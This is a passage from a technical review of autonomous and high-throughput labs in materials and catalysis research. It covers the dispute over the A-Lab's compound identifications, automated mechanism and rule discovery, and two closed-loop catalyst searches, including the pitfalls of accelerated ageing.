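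### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The best-known dispute about software that interprets X-ray data concerns the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds (71%) in 17 days. DFT calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable or nearly stable, and the researchers believed that nobody had previously reported making 52 of them.

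Robots mixed the starting powders, heated them in a furnace, ground the product and placed it in a diffractometer for an eight-minute scan. Software then identified the compounds in the powder. If the target made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab recorded a success and stopped. If not, it tried another recipe. It tested 355 recipes, and 37% produced their target. Most successes came from recipes modelled on the published literature. The closed loop improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had initially not formed at all.

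The software read each pattern in two stages. A neural network, trained on simulated patterns of known compounds and the target, proposed which compounds were present. A second program then carried out a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until the calculated pattern matches the measured one. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain in the corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that they trained this second program on eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. The A-Lab then applied it to targets spanning dozens of elements, and people took over when a fit was poor.

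### What the critics checked

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They reviewed all the claimed products, including partial successes and two that had needed manual help. They found problems with 35 of the 36 products classed as full successes, and many of these had more than one problem.

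| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Very poor fit, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| Structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

The most common problem concerns disorder, in which two elements randomly share the same positions in a crystal instead of each having its own. The A-Lab's targets were ordered because the database of calculated structures contains no disordered ones.

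Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two compounds that needed manual help, shows how the critics tested this. The predicted ordered crystal should give an extra diffraction peak at about 21.1°, and the measured pattern had none. The size of the crystal's repeating unit was also revealing. It was 4.203 Å, between 4.214 Å for magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å for nickel oxide. If size changes in proportion to composition, the share of nickel is

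(4.214 − 4.203)/(4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 26%,

close to the 25% in the recipe. The powder evidently had the right elements in the right ratio, but the magnesium and nickel were mixed at random. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years.

Other cases were harder to settle with X-rays. One target contained tin and antimony, whose atoms have 50 and 51 electrons. X-rays scatter from electrons, so the two elements look nearly the same in X-ray data, and the predicted compound and a known disordered one have almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues fitted the data well with the known compound plus some tin oxide.

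The critics' main objection to the method was that the A-Lab looked for evidence of the target without properly testing whether known materials could explain the pattern. The critics worked from digitised plots instead of the original data, and did not claim that their fits were definitive. Using digitised plots matters little for spotting a missing peak but more for judging small differences in the quality of a fit.

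### The correction and an independent test

*Author Correction*, published by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues in 2026, explains that "novel" in the A-Lab paper had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The word has been removed from the paper's title. The team also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. They then re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed this work. The re-analysis confirmed 36 successes and found four inconclusive, so the success rate is now 63%.

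The correction gives up the claim of novelty but defends most of the identifications. The two sides partly disagree about what counts as success. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that the correction accepts partially disordered versions of a target. The critics consider a disordered version that chemists already knew to be a different material from the one predicted. By the looser standard, the A-Lab is good at making powders with an intended composition, which is useful but a much smaller achievement than discovering 41 new compounds.

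The predictions were also part of the problem. Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the ingredients together, and most did not form in the predicted structure. They counted only ordered structures that nobody had reported before as successes, and three compounds clearly met this standard. Ten attempts gave disordered relatives of the predicted structure, and many others gave mixtures without the target. Their success rate can't be compared directly with the A-Lab's, because the chemistry and the definition of success both differ. They also cite a team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds within a single well-understood chemical family. Their own results still show that disorder is common enough for any automated laboratory to test for it every time.

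### How later systems read diffraction patterns

The A-Lab now uses a program called *Dara* (2025), which ranks combinations of compounds by how well they fit the X-ray data. Its search for possible compounds includes databases of known crystals, which addresses the critics' objection more directly than a better fit to the target would.

People also check the results. *The Precursor Genome* (2026) describes an A-Lab campaign of 1,035 samples in which researchers confirmed or rejected the fits that *Dara* proposed. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) starts with the same number of samples and excludes 26 whose powders could not be recovered automatically and another nine with poor fits, leaving 1,000. *AutoXRD* (2026), a set of language-model agents for reading diffraction patterns, is likewise intended as decision support, not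 as a replacement for expert review.

The A-Lab campaign produced 1,950 refinements. An expert who spent five minutes on each would need about 160 hours, or four working weeks, to check them all. Robots may therefore make samples faster than people can verify them.

Expert review also cannot recover information missing from the measurement. An expert looking at the tin and antimony pattern faces the same ambiguity as the software. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey, concludes that future campaigns need independent kinds of measurement and should count attempted, reported and confirmed compounds separately.

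### How a loop could produce a false rule about copper

In the A-Lab's closed loop, the robots tried another recipe after the software reported a failure, so they had another chance if the report was wrong, but a reported success ended the search for that target. False successes therefore tended to remain in the results, and a faster laboratory would have accumulated them faster.

In a catalyst project, a misreading could influence every later choice. Suppose a team uses a closed loop to find out whether the active copper is fully metallic, but the X-ray beam slowly turns oxidised copper into metal. Suppose also that every catalyst starts with 20% oxidised copper, and each scan converts a tenth of what remains. The software scans poor catalysts once but scans good ones ten times in the same spot, because they seem more interesting.

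Suppose 18% of the copper in a poor catalyst is still oxidised after one scan, and only 7% of the copper in a good one is still oxidised after ten. Metallic copper would then appear to make more ethylene, even though all the catalysts started out the same. More cycles would strengthen the pattern, and software looking for a rule could propose metallic catalysts for the next round. The spectra and the fits could all be accurate, and the error would come from the loop scanning good catalysts more than poor ones.

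Repeating a measurement on the same spot would not reveal this error. The team would need to give every catalyst the same X-ray dose before comparing them, or measure a fresh spot each time. It could also choose some samples at random, so that the number of scans does not depend on performance. If SLAC's project has time for about 45 X-ray measurements, and 15 of them go to repeats and reference samples, it could use several of those for fresh spots and randomly chosen catalysts.

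## Two studies that extracted mechanisms and rules automatically

Before DOE funded the SLAC-led project, separate studies had used software to identify reaction mechanisms and to find rules for good catalysts. *Autonomous closed-loop mechanistic investigation of molecular electrochemistry via automation* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform that recognised one type of mechanism and measured its rate without manual intervention. *Learning Design Rules for Selective Oxidation Catalysts from High-Throughput Experimentation* (Foppa, Sutton and colleagues, 2022) reports rules that an algorithm found in tests of 120 catalysts. The 2022 paper is the published version of the 2021 preprint on propylene oxidation.

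### Reading a mechanism from a voltammogram

The platform studied cobalt tetraphenylporphyrin dissolved with an organohalide, a carbon compound that contains chlorine, bromine or iodine. The cobalt first picks up an electron from the electrode, then attacks the organohalide and bonds to its carbon. Chemists call this an EC mechanism, for an electron transfer (E) followed by a chemical step (C). Many metal catalysts activate organohalides in a similar way, but the platform measured only this activation step, not a complete catalytic cycle.

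Cyclic voltammetry can detect the chemical step. An instrument sweeps the voltage down and back up while recording the current. On the way down, the cobalt gains electrons, which produces a peak in the current. On the way back up, it loses them, which produces a second peak in the opposite direction. Cobalt that has bonded to the organohalide in the meantime can't lose its electron, so the second peak shrinks.

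The size of the effect depends on the speed of the sweep. With plenty of organohalide, the share of cobalt that reacts in a time t is roughly

1 − exp(−k₀[RX]t),

where k₀ is the rate constant and [RX] the concentration of organohalide. For 1-bromobutane, k₀ is about 31 litres per mole per second. At 10 millimoles per litre, 17% of the cobalt reacts in 0.6 seconds and 84% in 6 seconds. Those are about the times between the two peaks at sweep speeds of 1 and 0.1 volts per second. The estimate ignores the movement of molecules to and from the electrode.

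A chemist can calculate a reliable rate only if the second peak is 65 to 75% as high as the first. To see how often this happens, Sheng and colleagues had the platform measure 2,520 voltammograms of 1-bromobutane at different concentrations and sweep speeds, which took about 50 hours. Only 4.2% of the conditions were suitable.

### The classifier

The platform recognises mechanisms with a neural network that Hoar, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described in *Electrochemical Mechanistic Analysis from Cyclic Voltammograms Based on Deep Learning*. It gives each of five mechanisms a score:

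- E: an electron transfer alone;
- EC: an electron transfer, then a chemical step;
- CE: a chemical step, then an electron transfer;
- ECE: two electron transfers with a chemical step between them;
- DISP1: similar to ECE, but the second electron comes from another molecule in the solution.

The researchers trained the network on simulated voltammograms with added noise. The combined vote of eight copies of the network identified the right mechanism in 98.5% of simulated tests. It also matched the accepted mechanism for six real systems, which together covered all five mechanisms. One of the six was the cobalt compound with 1-bromobutane, so the later platform began with a reaction its classifier had already classified correctly.

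Without the sweep speeds, the network's accuracy fell to 92.0%, and it misclassified 17% of plain electron transfers as EC. That error rate would be a serious problem in a closed loop that searches for conditions with a high EC score. Over 15 attempts on plain electron transfers, with independent errors, the chance of at least one false EC result would be 94%. With the sweep speeds, the network made this mistake in almost none of the simulated cases.

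### A loop in two stages

In the first stage, Bayesian optimisation varies the concentration and sweep speeds to find the highest EC score. Each test consists of six voltammograms. For 1-bromobutane, the software ran six random tests and nine that it chose based on the results. If the score never exceeds 50%, the experiment ends.

The second stage looks for conditions in the narrow range suitable for measuring the rate. A statistical model predicts the ratio of the two peaks at untested conditions, and the software updates the model after every test. In a simulation without these updates, the success rate fell by nearly half.

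From the suitable voltammograms the software calculates an observed rate, k_obs, at each concentration and fits

k_obs = k₀[RX]ⁿ.

For 1-bromobutane, n was 1.01, so doubling the concentration doubles the rate. That fits a step in which one organohalide molecule reacts with one cobalt compound. Three runs gave a k₀ of 31 ± 1, compared with a published value of 30. For chloroacetonitrile, which is much more reactive, the platform measured a k₀ of 16,000, compared with a published value of 19,000.

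One run took 12 hours and used 204 voltammograms, less than a tenth of the 2,520 in the exhaustive search. But few chemists would search exhaustively to find one rate. In a more realistic comparison, Sheng and colleagues estimate that the loop takes about 60% less time than a person who needs an hour per test.

### New substances and one exception

The team then measured rates for up to 30 organohalides. The fastest reacted more than ten million times as fast as the slowest. The platform also had to detect when the mechanism was absent, and it correctly stopped after the first stage with acetonitrile, which does not react with the cobalt compound.

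The software also stopped with 4-chlorobutyronitrile, which surprised the researchers because this substance does react, and versions with one carbon more or fewer follow the EC mechanism. They repeated the measurements by hand, ruled out impurities and a dirty electrode, and confirmed the anomaly the software had found. The researchers themselves tentatively proposed that the cobalt passes an electron to the molecule without bonding to it, which creates a reactive fragment called a radical.

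People also worked out how the cobalt attacks the other organohalides. They compared benzyl bromides with different chemical groups and found that electron-withdrawing groups tend to speed up the reaction. This trend and other results support a mechanism in which the cobalt bonds to the carbon as the halogen leaves. The voltammograms alone would have shown only that a chemical step followed the electron transfer.

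The platform identified a known mechanism and measured its rate, and both results held for new substances. The chemistry suited this method because everything reacted in solution and the electrode stayed clean through thousands of measurements. A copper electrode that changes structure during the reaction would be much harder to study this way.

### Searching 1,220 measurements for a rule

Foppa and colleagues looked for patterns in a table of 1,220 measurements on 120 catalysts, which contained ruthenium, tungsten and phosphorus in different proportions on silica. A high-throughput laboratory had tested the catalysts at several temperatures between 200 and 400 °C. The aim was to turn propylene into acrolein and acrylic acid, two valuable chemicals, without burning it.

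The algorithm looked for a high yield, the share of the propylene fed in that becomes one of these two products. Yield combines activity and selectivity but does not include stability. If 40% of the propylene reacts and 60% of that becomes the wanted products, the yield is 24%.

Good results were rare. Half of the measurements had yields below 2%, only 41 exceeded 20%, and the best was 26.85%. A model trained to predict every result accurately would be fitted mostly to poor catalysts. Subgroup discovery instead looks for simple conditions that pick out an unusual group, regardless of how well they describe the rest.

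The algorithm could use 11 quantities: the temperature, the phosphorus content and nine properties of the elements' free atoms. It averaged each atomic property over the catalyst's composition:

average = Σ xᵢφᵢ,

where xᵢ is the share of element i and φᵢ its value. For example, a mixture of 60% of an element with a value of 4.5 eV and 40% of one with 3.2 eV has an average of 3.98 eV. The formula works for any elements, so a rule based on it can apply to catalysts that contain elements absent from the original data.

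### A toy example

Take eight invented measurements:

| Test | Temperature (°C) | Phosphorus | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 60% | 4% |
| B | 300 | 60% | 24% |
| C | 300 | 40% | 6% |
| D | 300 | 58% | 22% |
| E | 350 | 60% | 8% |
| F | 350 | 40% | 2% |
| G | 250 | 40% | 1% |
| H | 300 | 30% | 5% |

The average yield is 9%. A simple way to score a rule is to multiply the share of the data it selects by how far the average yield of those tests exceeds 9%.

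| Rule | Tests selected | Average yield | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 °C | B, C, D, H | 14.25% | 0.5 × 5.25 = 2.6 |
| Phosphorus above 55% | A, B, D, E | 14.5% | 0.5 × 5.5 = 2.75 |
| 300 °C and phosphorus above 55% | B, D | 23% | 0.25 × 14 = 3.5 |
| 300 °C and phosphorus above 59% | B | 24% | 0.125 × 15 = 1.9 |

The third rule has the highest score. The fourth has a slightly higher average yield, but it covers only one test and could easily be a fluke. Foppa and colleagues used the same kind of score, but replaced the difference between averages with a measure of how much the whole distribution of yields differs.

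A person still has to decide how much the size of the group matters. Several rules scored well on the real data. From those within 40% of the best score, the researchers chose the one whose group differed most from the rest. It has three conditions:

- a temperature of 280 to 300 °C;
- phosphorus above 55% of the listed elements (oxygen and the silica do not count);
- an average electronegativity of at least 3.910 and below 4.002 eV.

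Electronegativity describes how strongly an atom attracts electrons in a bond. Fifteen measurements met all three conditions, and their average yield was 24.15%, five times the overall average. The rule is good at avoiding poor catalysts, but it finds at most 15 of the 41 measurements with yields above 20%.

### Testing the rule on new elements

The researchers next applied the rule to catalysts with a fourth element. They fixed phosphorus at 60% and ruthenium at 5%, then divided the remaining 35% between tungsten and one of eight other elements. The electronegativity condition predicted that niobium, molybdenum and four others would make good catalysts at 5 to 17.5%, while tantalum and tellurium would need at least 17.5%. The measured yields followed this pattern. The best catalyst contained 35% tellurium and had a yield of 60.19%, more than twice the previous record.

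The three conditions did not do equally well:

| Condition | Result with a fourth element |
|---|---|
| 280 to 300 °C | Failed: the best yield came at 400 °C |
| Phosphorus above 55% | Not tested, because phosphorus stayed at 60% |
| Electronegativity of 3.910 to 4.002 eV | Correctly indicated how much of each element to add |

This was a prediction about new catalysts, but it did not explain why tellurium is so much better than the other elements. The researchers found a different rule in the results for catalysts with four and five elements. It required at least 360 °C and replaced phosphorus and electronegativity with two other atomic properties.

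The original data could not show that electronegativity was the cause either. A rule based on ruthenium content picked out 13 measurements that were just as unusual. Electronegativity may have worked partly because it limited the amount of ruthenium, which burns propylene if there is too much. But the two rules make very different predictions. The ruthenium rule required 15 to 25% ruthenium and would have rejected every catalyst with a fourth element, including the record holder.

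Foppa and colleagues say their rules "do not necessarily reflect causality". They suggest that phosphorus helps by keeping ruthenium atoms apart, but call their interpretation speculative. X-ray absorption could test this by measuring how many ruthenium neighbours each ruthenium atom has. If separation is the cause, a catalyst with enough phosphorus but clustered ruthenium should burn more propylene, whereas the phosphorus condition alone would still predict a good catalyst. An experiment where the two predictions differ is the best way to tell a mechanistic rule from a correlation.

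### Newer work on rules

In 2025, *Modeling Time-On-Stream Catalyst Reactivity in the Selective Hydrogenation of Concentrated Acetylene Streams* applied subgroup discovery to palladium, silver, gold and copper catalysts to study how their reactivity changes over time, which matters for stability. The rule for alloys that convert all the acetylene sets minimum values for the distance between atoms and the binding energy of carbon just below the surface. A second method, SISSO, which searches for short formulas that fit the data, predicted the selectivity of new palladium alloys at two points during a run.

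*Rethinking catalysis*, published in 2026, argues that chemists should rely more on correlations of this kind and less on simulations of every step, mainly because real catalysis is too intricate for any single physical model. This is reasonable for choosing the next catalyst, but a correlation can fail without warning when a new material works by a different mechanism, a limit that Foppa and colleagues acknowledge for their own rules.

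Language models can make correlations sound more like explanations. In *Reasoning Language Model as Rule Finder* (2025), one agent proposed that benzoic acids with electron-withdrawing groups give high yields in a catalytic reaction. It later listed an acid with an amino group among the good examples, although amino groups donate electrons. A second agent flagged the contradiction. Checks like this make a rule more consistent with the data, but they do not test whether electron withdrawal causes the high yields.

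### From a fixed list to a new mechanism

A classifier can only choose from the mechanisms on its list. Esquivel, Campos-Gonzalez-Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Neural Posterior Estimation and Model Selection for Chemical Reaction Networks*, call this the "closed-world assumption". Their network gives each listed mechanism a probability, and in simulations these probabilities were accurate to within about 1% on average. The network chose the correct mechanism in 94% of cases with three candidates and 86% with four.

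Like ISAAC's confidence scores, these probabilities can mislead if the right mechanism is missing, because a mechanism that fits the data badly can still get a high probability if the others fit worse. Suppose the chance of seeing the data is one in a million under mechanism A and one in 20 million under each of B and C. If all three were equally likely at the start, A gets a probability of 1/(1 + 0.05 + 0.05), or 91%. When Esquivel and colleagues applied their method to a real side reaction, one of three candidates received 92%. They also checked that simulated curves matched the measurements, which makes a gross error less likely, but a fourth mechanism could match them too.

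Adding mechanisms to the list helps only to some extent. Hoar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Redox-Detecting Deep Learning for Mechanism Discernment in Cyclic Voltammograms*, expanded the voltammetry classifier to cover eight mechanisms and up to four separate electron-transfer events. The training data include only events that do not affect one another, which excludes reactions in which one molecule takes up several electrons in turn, as carbon dioxide does when it is reduced to ethylene.

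SPARK, an online tool, is more flexible. It estimates which elementary steps are present in a voltammogram and can report several combinations that fit. Ten steps that could each be present or absent would give 1,024 combinations, far more than anyone would list by hand, but SPARK still cannot find a step that its designers left out.

Language models can propose mechanisms that nobody has listed in advance. In *Autonomous Chemical Mechanistic Discovery through Agentic Reasoning and Validation*, Li, Mi and colleagues (2026) gave their system, ARCHE, an unpublished reaction driven by blue light, so it could not have found the answer in the literature. ARCHE proposed six ways in which the reaction might start and tested them with quantum calculations. It rejected one group because the barriers reached 192 kilojoules per mole, too high for room temperature. It also rejected direct absorption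 of light by the starting material, which would need at least 317 kilojoules per mole, because the light supplies only 266. It then revised its proposals and arrived at a radical pathway.

The rejections are fairly convincing because the margins are several times the typical DFT error. The radical pathway is less certain. It fits the chemists' earlier observation that trapping radicals suppresses the reaction, but ARCHE's own tests were all calculations.

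*Reaction-network reasoning with frontier models for experimentally confirmed catalyst-selectivity hypotheses* (2026) comes closer to what DOE wants from the SLAC-led project. Its system, CoThinker, has a language model reason about an explicit network of reaction steps and propose testable hypotheses about the points where pathways divide. One hypothesis led to a selective catalyst made from a simple mixed oxide of abundant elements. This result supports the hypothesis, but another mechanism might have predicted the same selectivity. Researchers could use SLAC's X-ray facilities to measure the intermediates on the working catalyst and narrow down the possible mechanisms.

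## Two automated searches for selective and durable catalysts

Foppa's algorithm looked for rules in a completed set of measurements that did not include stability. In two 2026 studies, software also chose which catalysts to test. A group at North Carolina State University (NC State) searched for selective catalysts, and a group from Honda and Kyoto University ranked catalysts by how well they worked after five hours at 900 °C.

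### Flex-Cat: choosing ligands and conditions together

The NC State system, Flex-Cat, is a self-driving laboratory that the researchers used to study hydroformylation. This reaction adds carbon monoxide and hydrogen to a molecule with a carbon–carbon double bond. With propylene, it is

C₃H₆ + CO + H₂ → C₃H₇CHO.

The product is an aldehyde, a raw material for plastics, surfactants and solvents. It has a linear form, in which the new carbon sits at the end of the chain, and a branched form, in which it sits in the middle. The catalyst is dissolved rhodium bound to phosphorus-based molecules called ligands. The ligands affect how fast the rhodium works and how much of each form it produces.

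According to NC State University's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand*, Flex-Cat ran 680 experiments with 16 ligands in three campaigns. One campaign targeted the linear product, one the branched product, and one ligands that could switch between the two. The underlying paper, *An Autonomous Lab for Data-Driven Homogeneous Catalysis*, appeared in Nature Communications on 20 June. "Homogeneous" means the catalyst is dissolved along with the reacting molecules.

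Flex-Cat varies the ligand and the reaction conditions together because the best ligand may depend on the conditions. Suppose ligand A gives 60% linear product at 90 °C and 50% at 120 °C, while ligand B gives 45% and 75%. A chemist who first compares the ligands at 90 °C, then tries other temperatures with the better one, will settle on A at 90 °C and never test B at 120 °C, the best combination. Testing every combination would take far too long. If temperature, pressure and concentration had ten settings each, 16 ligands would give 16,000 combinations, and 680 experiments would cover about 4% of them.

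The software uses a form of Bayesian optimisation that handles both continuous and discrete choices. Temperature is continuous, so results at 100 and 110 °C help to predict the result at 105 °C. Ligands are separate options, so the model has to learn about each one from its own tests or from its resemblance to others. The researchers call their method "hierarchical" and "plate-constrained". Flex-Cat runs several small reactors in parallel, and those on one plate presumably have to share some settings, so the software must choose a useful set of experiments for the whole plate.

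### Higher activity and switchable ligands

Flex-Cat found combinations that raised the turnover frequency, the rate at which each rhodium atom makes product, more than 2.5-fold. Neither the paper's abstract nor the university's announcement states the baseline. It could be a standard industrial ligand or an early result from the same campaign, which would be much easier to beat. A higher temperature alone could also produce a gain of this size. For a reaction with an activation energy of 80 kilojoules per mole, warming the reactor from 100 to 114 °C would raise the rate about 2.5-fold.

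The switchable ligands are more interesting. With these, the same catalyst favours the linear product under some conditions and the branched one under others, so a plant could in principle follow demand without replacing its catalyst. The change in energy can be small. At 100 °C, going from three parts linear and one part branched to the reverse requires the gap between the two barriers to shift by

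RT ln 9 ≈ 6.8 kilojoules per mole.

Chemists already know that raising the carbon monoxide pressure can cause such a shift, because carbon monoxide competes with the ligands for places on the rhodium and can change how many ligands stay attached.

A search for switchable ligands also needs a different kind of score, one based on at least two experiments under different conditions. A single experiment can show that a ligand gives mostly linear product, but not that it can switch.

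The researchers confirmed the top candidates in 20-millilitre reactors, ten times the volume of those used in the search. They also report trends linking the ligands' structure to their selectivity and flexibility. With only 16 ligands, these trends could easily be coincidental. Predicting the behaviour of a ligand outside the library would be a good test, but the announcement describes no such test. None of the three campaigns aimed for stability.

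### Making and ageing 1,493 exhaust catalysts

A three-way catalyst in a petrol car removes three kinds of pollutant at once. It burns carbon monoxide and unburned hydrocarbons and turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen. Mikami, Kamiyama and colleagues (2026), in *Post-ageing guided closed-loop discovery of multi-element alloy catalysts*, searched for alloys that do this better than palladium. They began with five possible metals and gradually expanded the list to 19. One cycle of the search went as follows:

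1. Choose. Software proposes the metals, their proportions and the conditions for making the catalyst.
2. Make. A machine measures out the metal solutions and injects them into a hot mixture of water and ethanol, where the metals form tiny particles. The particles flow into a bottle of alumina powder, which carries them.
3. Prepare. The powder goes through filtering, rinsing and overnight drying, and 100 milligrams go into a quartz tube.
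4. Age. The catalyst spends five hours at 900 °C in steam and nitrogen, with the gas switching between an excess of oxygen and an excess of fuel, as it does in a car.
5. Test. The machine heats the catalyst from 100 to 500 °C in model exhaust and measures how much of each pollutant disappears.
6. Learn. The software adds the results to its data and proposes the next batch.

Machines did most of the work in steps 2, 4 and 5. Mikami and colleagues mention no robot for step 3, so people probably filtered the powders and filled the tubes. Although the study was a closed loop, it was therefore only partly a self-driving laboratory. If filtering and filling took ten minutes per catalyst, they required about 250 hours in total.

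Testing the catalysts was slower than making them. *High-throughput synthesis of multi-element alloy nanoparticles using solvothermal continuous-flow reactor* (Mukoyoshi, Kusada and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine of this kind that needs 30 minutes per sample and can make 20 different samples in one run. The test equipment held 25 catalysts and produced 75 sets of data a week. At that rate, 1,493 tests take about 20 weeks, whereas making the samples at 30 minutes each takes about a month of continuous operation. The last 55 catalysts did not go through the ageing test.

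### Working backwards from the target

An ordinary model predicts a catalyst's performance from its recipe. Mikami and colleagues also did the reverse, which they call inverse analysis. They set targets for four gases (nitric oxide, carbon monoxide, propylene and isopentane) and used software to search for recipes likely to meet every target. Because several recipes can give the same performance, the search produces a range of recipes, some more likely than others.

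The first of their two methods uses Bayesian optimisation to estimate the probability that a recipe will reach the target for each gas, then multiplies the four probabilities. This favours balanced catalysts. A recipe with a 95% chance for three gases but only 10% for the fourth scores 0.95³ × 0.1, or about 9%, while one with a 60% chance for each scores 13%. The second method uses a joint statistical model of recipes and results to calculate the probability of each recipe given the target results. Both methods then use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters promising recipes, to find the highest-scoring ones.

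Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the four gases behave independently, but the removal of nitric oxide depends on the burning of isopentane. Nitric oxide needs a catalyst surface with little oxygen on it, and isopentane is hard to burn. Each isopentane molecule uses eight oxygen molecules, so burning the 120 parts per million in the test gas takes about a fifth of the oxygen supplied. With palladium, oxygen remained in the gas until isopentane started to burn quickly at about 350 °C. The oxygen level then dropped sharply, and the removal of nitric oxide began. A test gas without a hydrocarbon this hard to burn could make a catalyst look better at removing nitric oxide than it would be in a car.

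### How much the predictions helped

Of the 1,493 catalysts, 106 converted half of the pollutants at a temperature at least 5 °C lower than palladium did. By a different measure, 124 converted at least two percentage points more of all four gases than palladium did between 150 and 450 °C. The researchers also compared 393 randomly chosen recipes with 382 predicted ones.

| Improvement over palladium | Random | Predicted | Ratio |
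|---|---|---|---|
| Half-conversion at least 5 °C lower | 1.3% | 27.0% | 21 |
| Conversion at 350 °C at least 2 points higher | 3.1% | 44.3% | 14 |
| Conversion from 150 to 450 °C at least 2 points higher | 1.5% | 37.2% | 25 |

Prediction clearly worked better than random choice. Mikami and colleagues conclude that it made discovery more than 20 times as efficient, but that figure is probably too high for the study as a whole. It comes from a comparison of only 775 catalysts, and the article does not explain how the researchers selected them. By the first measure, about 103 of the 382 predicted catalysts succeeded, which is almost all of the 106 successes in the entire study. The roughly 700 catalysts outside the comparison must therefore have produced hardly any. If software proposed all of those too, about 9% of the predicted catalysts succeeded overall, seven times the random rate.

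Random choice is also a weak baseline. The random recipes drew almost evenly on all 19 metals, while the predicted ones concentrated on palladium, rhodium and gallium. Car makers already use palladium and rhodium, so a chemist would have started with them without software. The catalyst that the article presents as a representative success contains gallium, rhodium, palladium, iridium and platinum. It converted half of the nitric oxide at a temperature about 200 °C lower than palladium did, an impressive result, but four of its five metals are scarce platinum-group metals. The software did not penalize them because its score left out cost, which Mikami and colleagues plan to add.

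### What ageing did to the alloys

The strongest argument for ageing every catalyst comes from two that a search testing only fresh catalysts would have ranked in the wrong order. Both contain iron, nickel, copper, palladium and platinum, but one is 79% platinum and the other is a more even mixture. At 350 °C, ageing lowered the platinum-rich catalyst's conversion of nitric oxide by 88 percentage points, so it must have fallen from at least 88% to 12% or less. Ageing raised the more even mixture's conversion by 52 points, from 48% or less to at least 52%.

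The team tested 508 catalysts both fresh and aged. At 350 °C, 22% improved for all four gases, 11% got worse for all four, and the rest improved for some and got worse for others. Mikami and colleagues emphasise that over 99% changed in some way. This is a weak finding, because two measurements of even a stable catalyst would rarely agree exactly.

To explain the opposite results, the researchers examined the particles under an electron microscope. In both catalysts, clumps of particles about 20 nanometres across or smaller had grown to more than 50 nanometres, so growth alone could not explain the difference. They then let carbon monoxide stick to the surfaces and measured its infrared signal. After ageing, the platinum-rich catalyst no longer showed the signal of carbon monoxide on platinum. In the even mixture, signals of carbon monoxide on both copper and platinum appeared. The researchers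 propose that heat brought copper and platinum together at the surface, where they form more active sites.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it rests on only two catalysts, which the team examined at room temperature after the test. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish a quantitative link between the rearrangement and performance. Operando measurements on a series of alloys with different amounts of copper would test the hypothesis better, and X-ray facilities such as SLAC's are suited to such measurements.

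The article also explains the catalysts' performance by how they were made. It compares the even mixture with a much worse catalyst of supposedly identical composition, and attributes the difference to a lower preparation temperature and more alkali. However, the worse catalyst had about twice as much copper (23% of the metal instead of 11%) and a third less platinum. The better one also had larger particles, averaging 53 nanometres compared with 36, although the researchers argue that their preferred conditions prevent particles from growing. The software chose those conditions more often, but it changed the metals at the same time. To separate the effects of the metals from those of the conditions, the team would have to make one composition under several conditions.

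### Why stability is slow to measure

A slow decline is hard to see in a short test. A catalyst that loses 10% of its activity in a year loses about 0.1% in 100 hours. If the measurement error is 1%, the loss takes nearly 900 hours to become as large as the error. UC Santa Barbara notes that most laboratory studies last days, while catalysts deactivate over months to years.

Heat can shorten the wait because many kinds of damage speed up with temperature in the same way as chemical reactions. US emissions rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, use this to convert time in a car into time on a test bench:

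t_bench = t_car exp(B/T_bench − B/T_car).

The temperatures are in kelvin, and B describes how strongly ageing depends on temperature. (B appears as R in the rules, but here R is the gas constant.) Manufacturers can use a default B of 17,500. The next table shows the formula applied to five hours at 900 °C, with the default and two other values of B.

| B | Equivalent time at 700 °C | Equivalent time at 600 °C |
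|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 45 hours | 195 hours |
| 17,500 | 107 hours | 840 hours |
| 22,500 | 257 hours | 3,640 hours |

A car that covers 200,000 kilometres at an average of 50 kilometres per hour runs for 4,000 hours. The five-hour test could represent almost all of that time or only about 1% of it, depending on B and the exhaust temperature.

### How accelerated ageing can mislead

B can differ between catalysts, so the one that lasts longer at one temperature may not last longer at another. Suppose catalyst A has a B of 12,500 and lasts ten hours at 900 °C, while catalyst C has a B of 22,500 and lasts five. At 700 °C, A would last about 90 hours and C about 260. A search that aged every catalyst at 900 °C would rank A first, although C lasts almost three times as long in use.

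Measuring B for each catalyst would avoid this mistake but would take more tests. The official procedure, according to FindLaw, requires at least three catalysts of the same design, aged at different temperatures. With Honda's equipment, that would reduce the number of designs tested from 75 to 25 a week. A sensible compromise would be to age every design at 900 °C first, then repeat the test at lower temperatures for the best 50.

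High temperatures can also cause changes that rarely happen in normal use. The even mixture improved at 900 °C, perhaps because its metals rearranged. In a car whose exhaust stays much cooler, the same catalyst might take a very long time to improve. The manufacturer could heat it before installing it, but would have to know this was necessary.

Besides heat, sulphur from fuel and phosphorus from engine oil can age exhaust catalysts by poisoning them, and the ageing gas that Mikami and colleagues describe contains neither. The US rules add 10% to the bench time to cover deterioration from causes other than heat. That may be enough for a familiar design but is risky for a new alloy that sulphur might damage much more than it damages palladium.

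Accelerated ageing would be even harder to do with copper electrodes that make ethylene. Kok and colleagues found that copper moves towards the electrical contact, so the damage depends on the voltage across the electrode as well as on temperature. Raising the current would speed up the test but also change the voltage pattern that causes the damage.

### Cost and human work

The two searches differ in more than the reaction.

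| | Flex-Cat | Exhaust catalysts |
|---|---|---|
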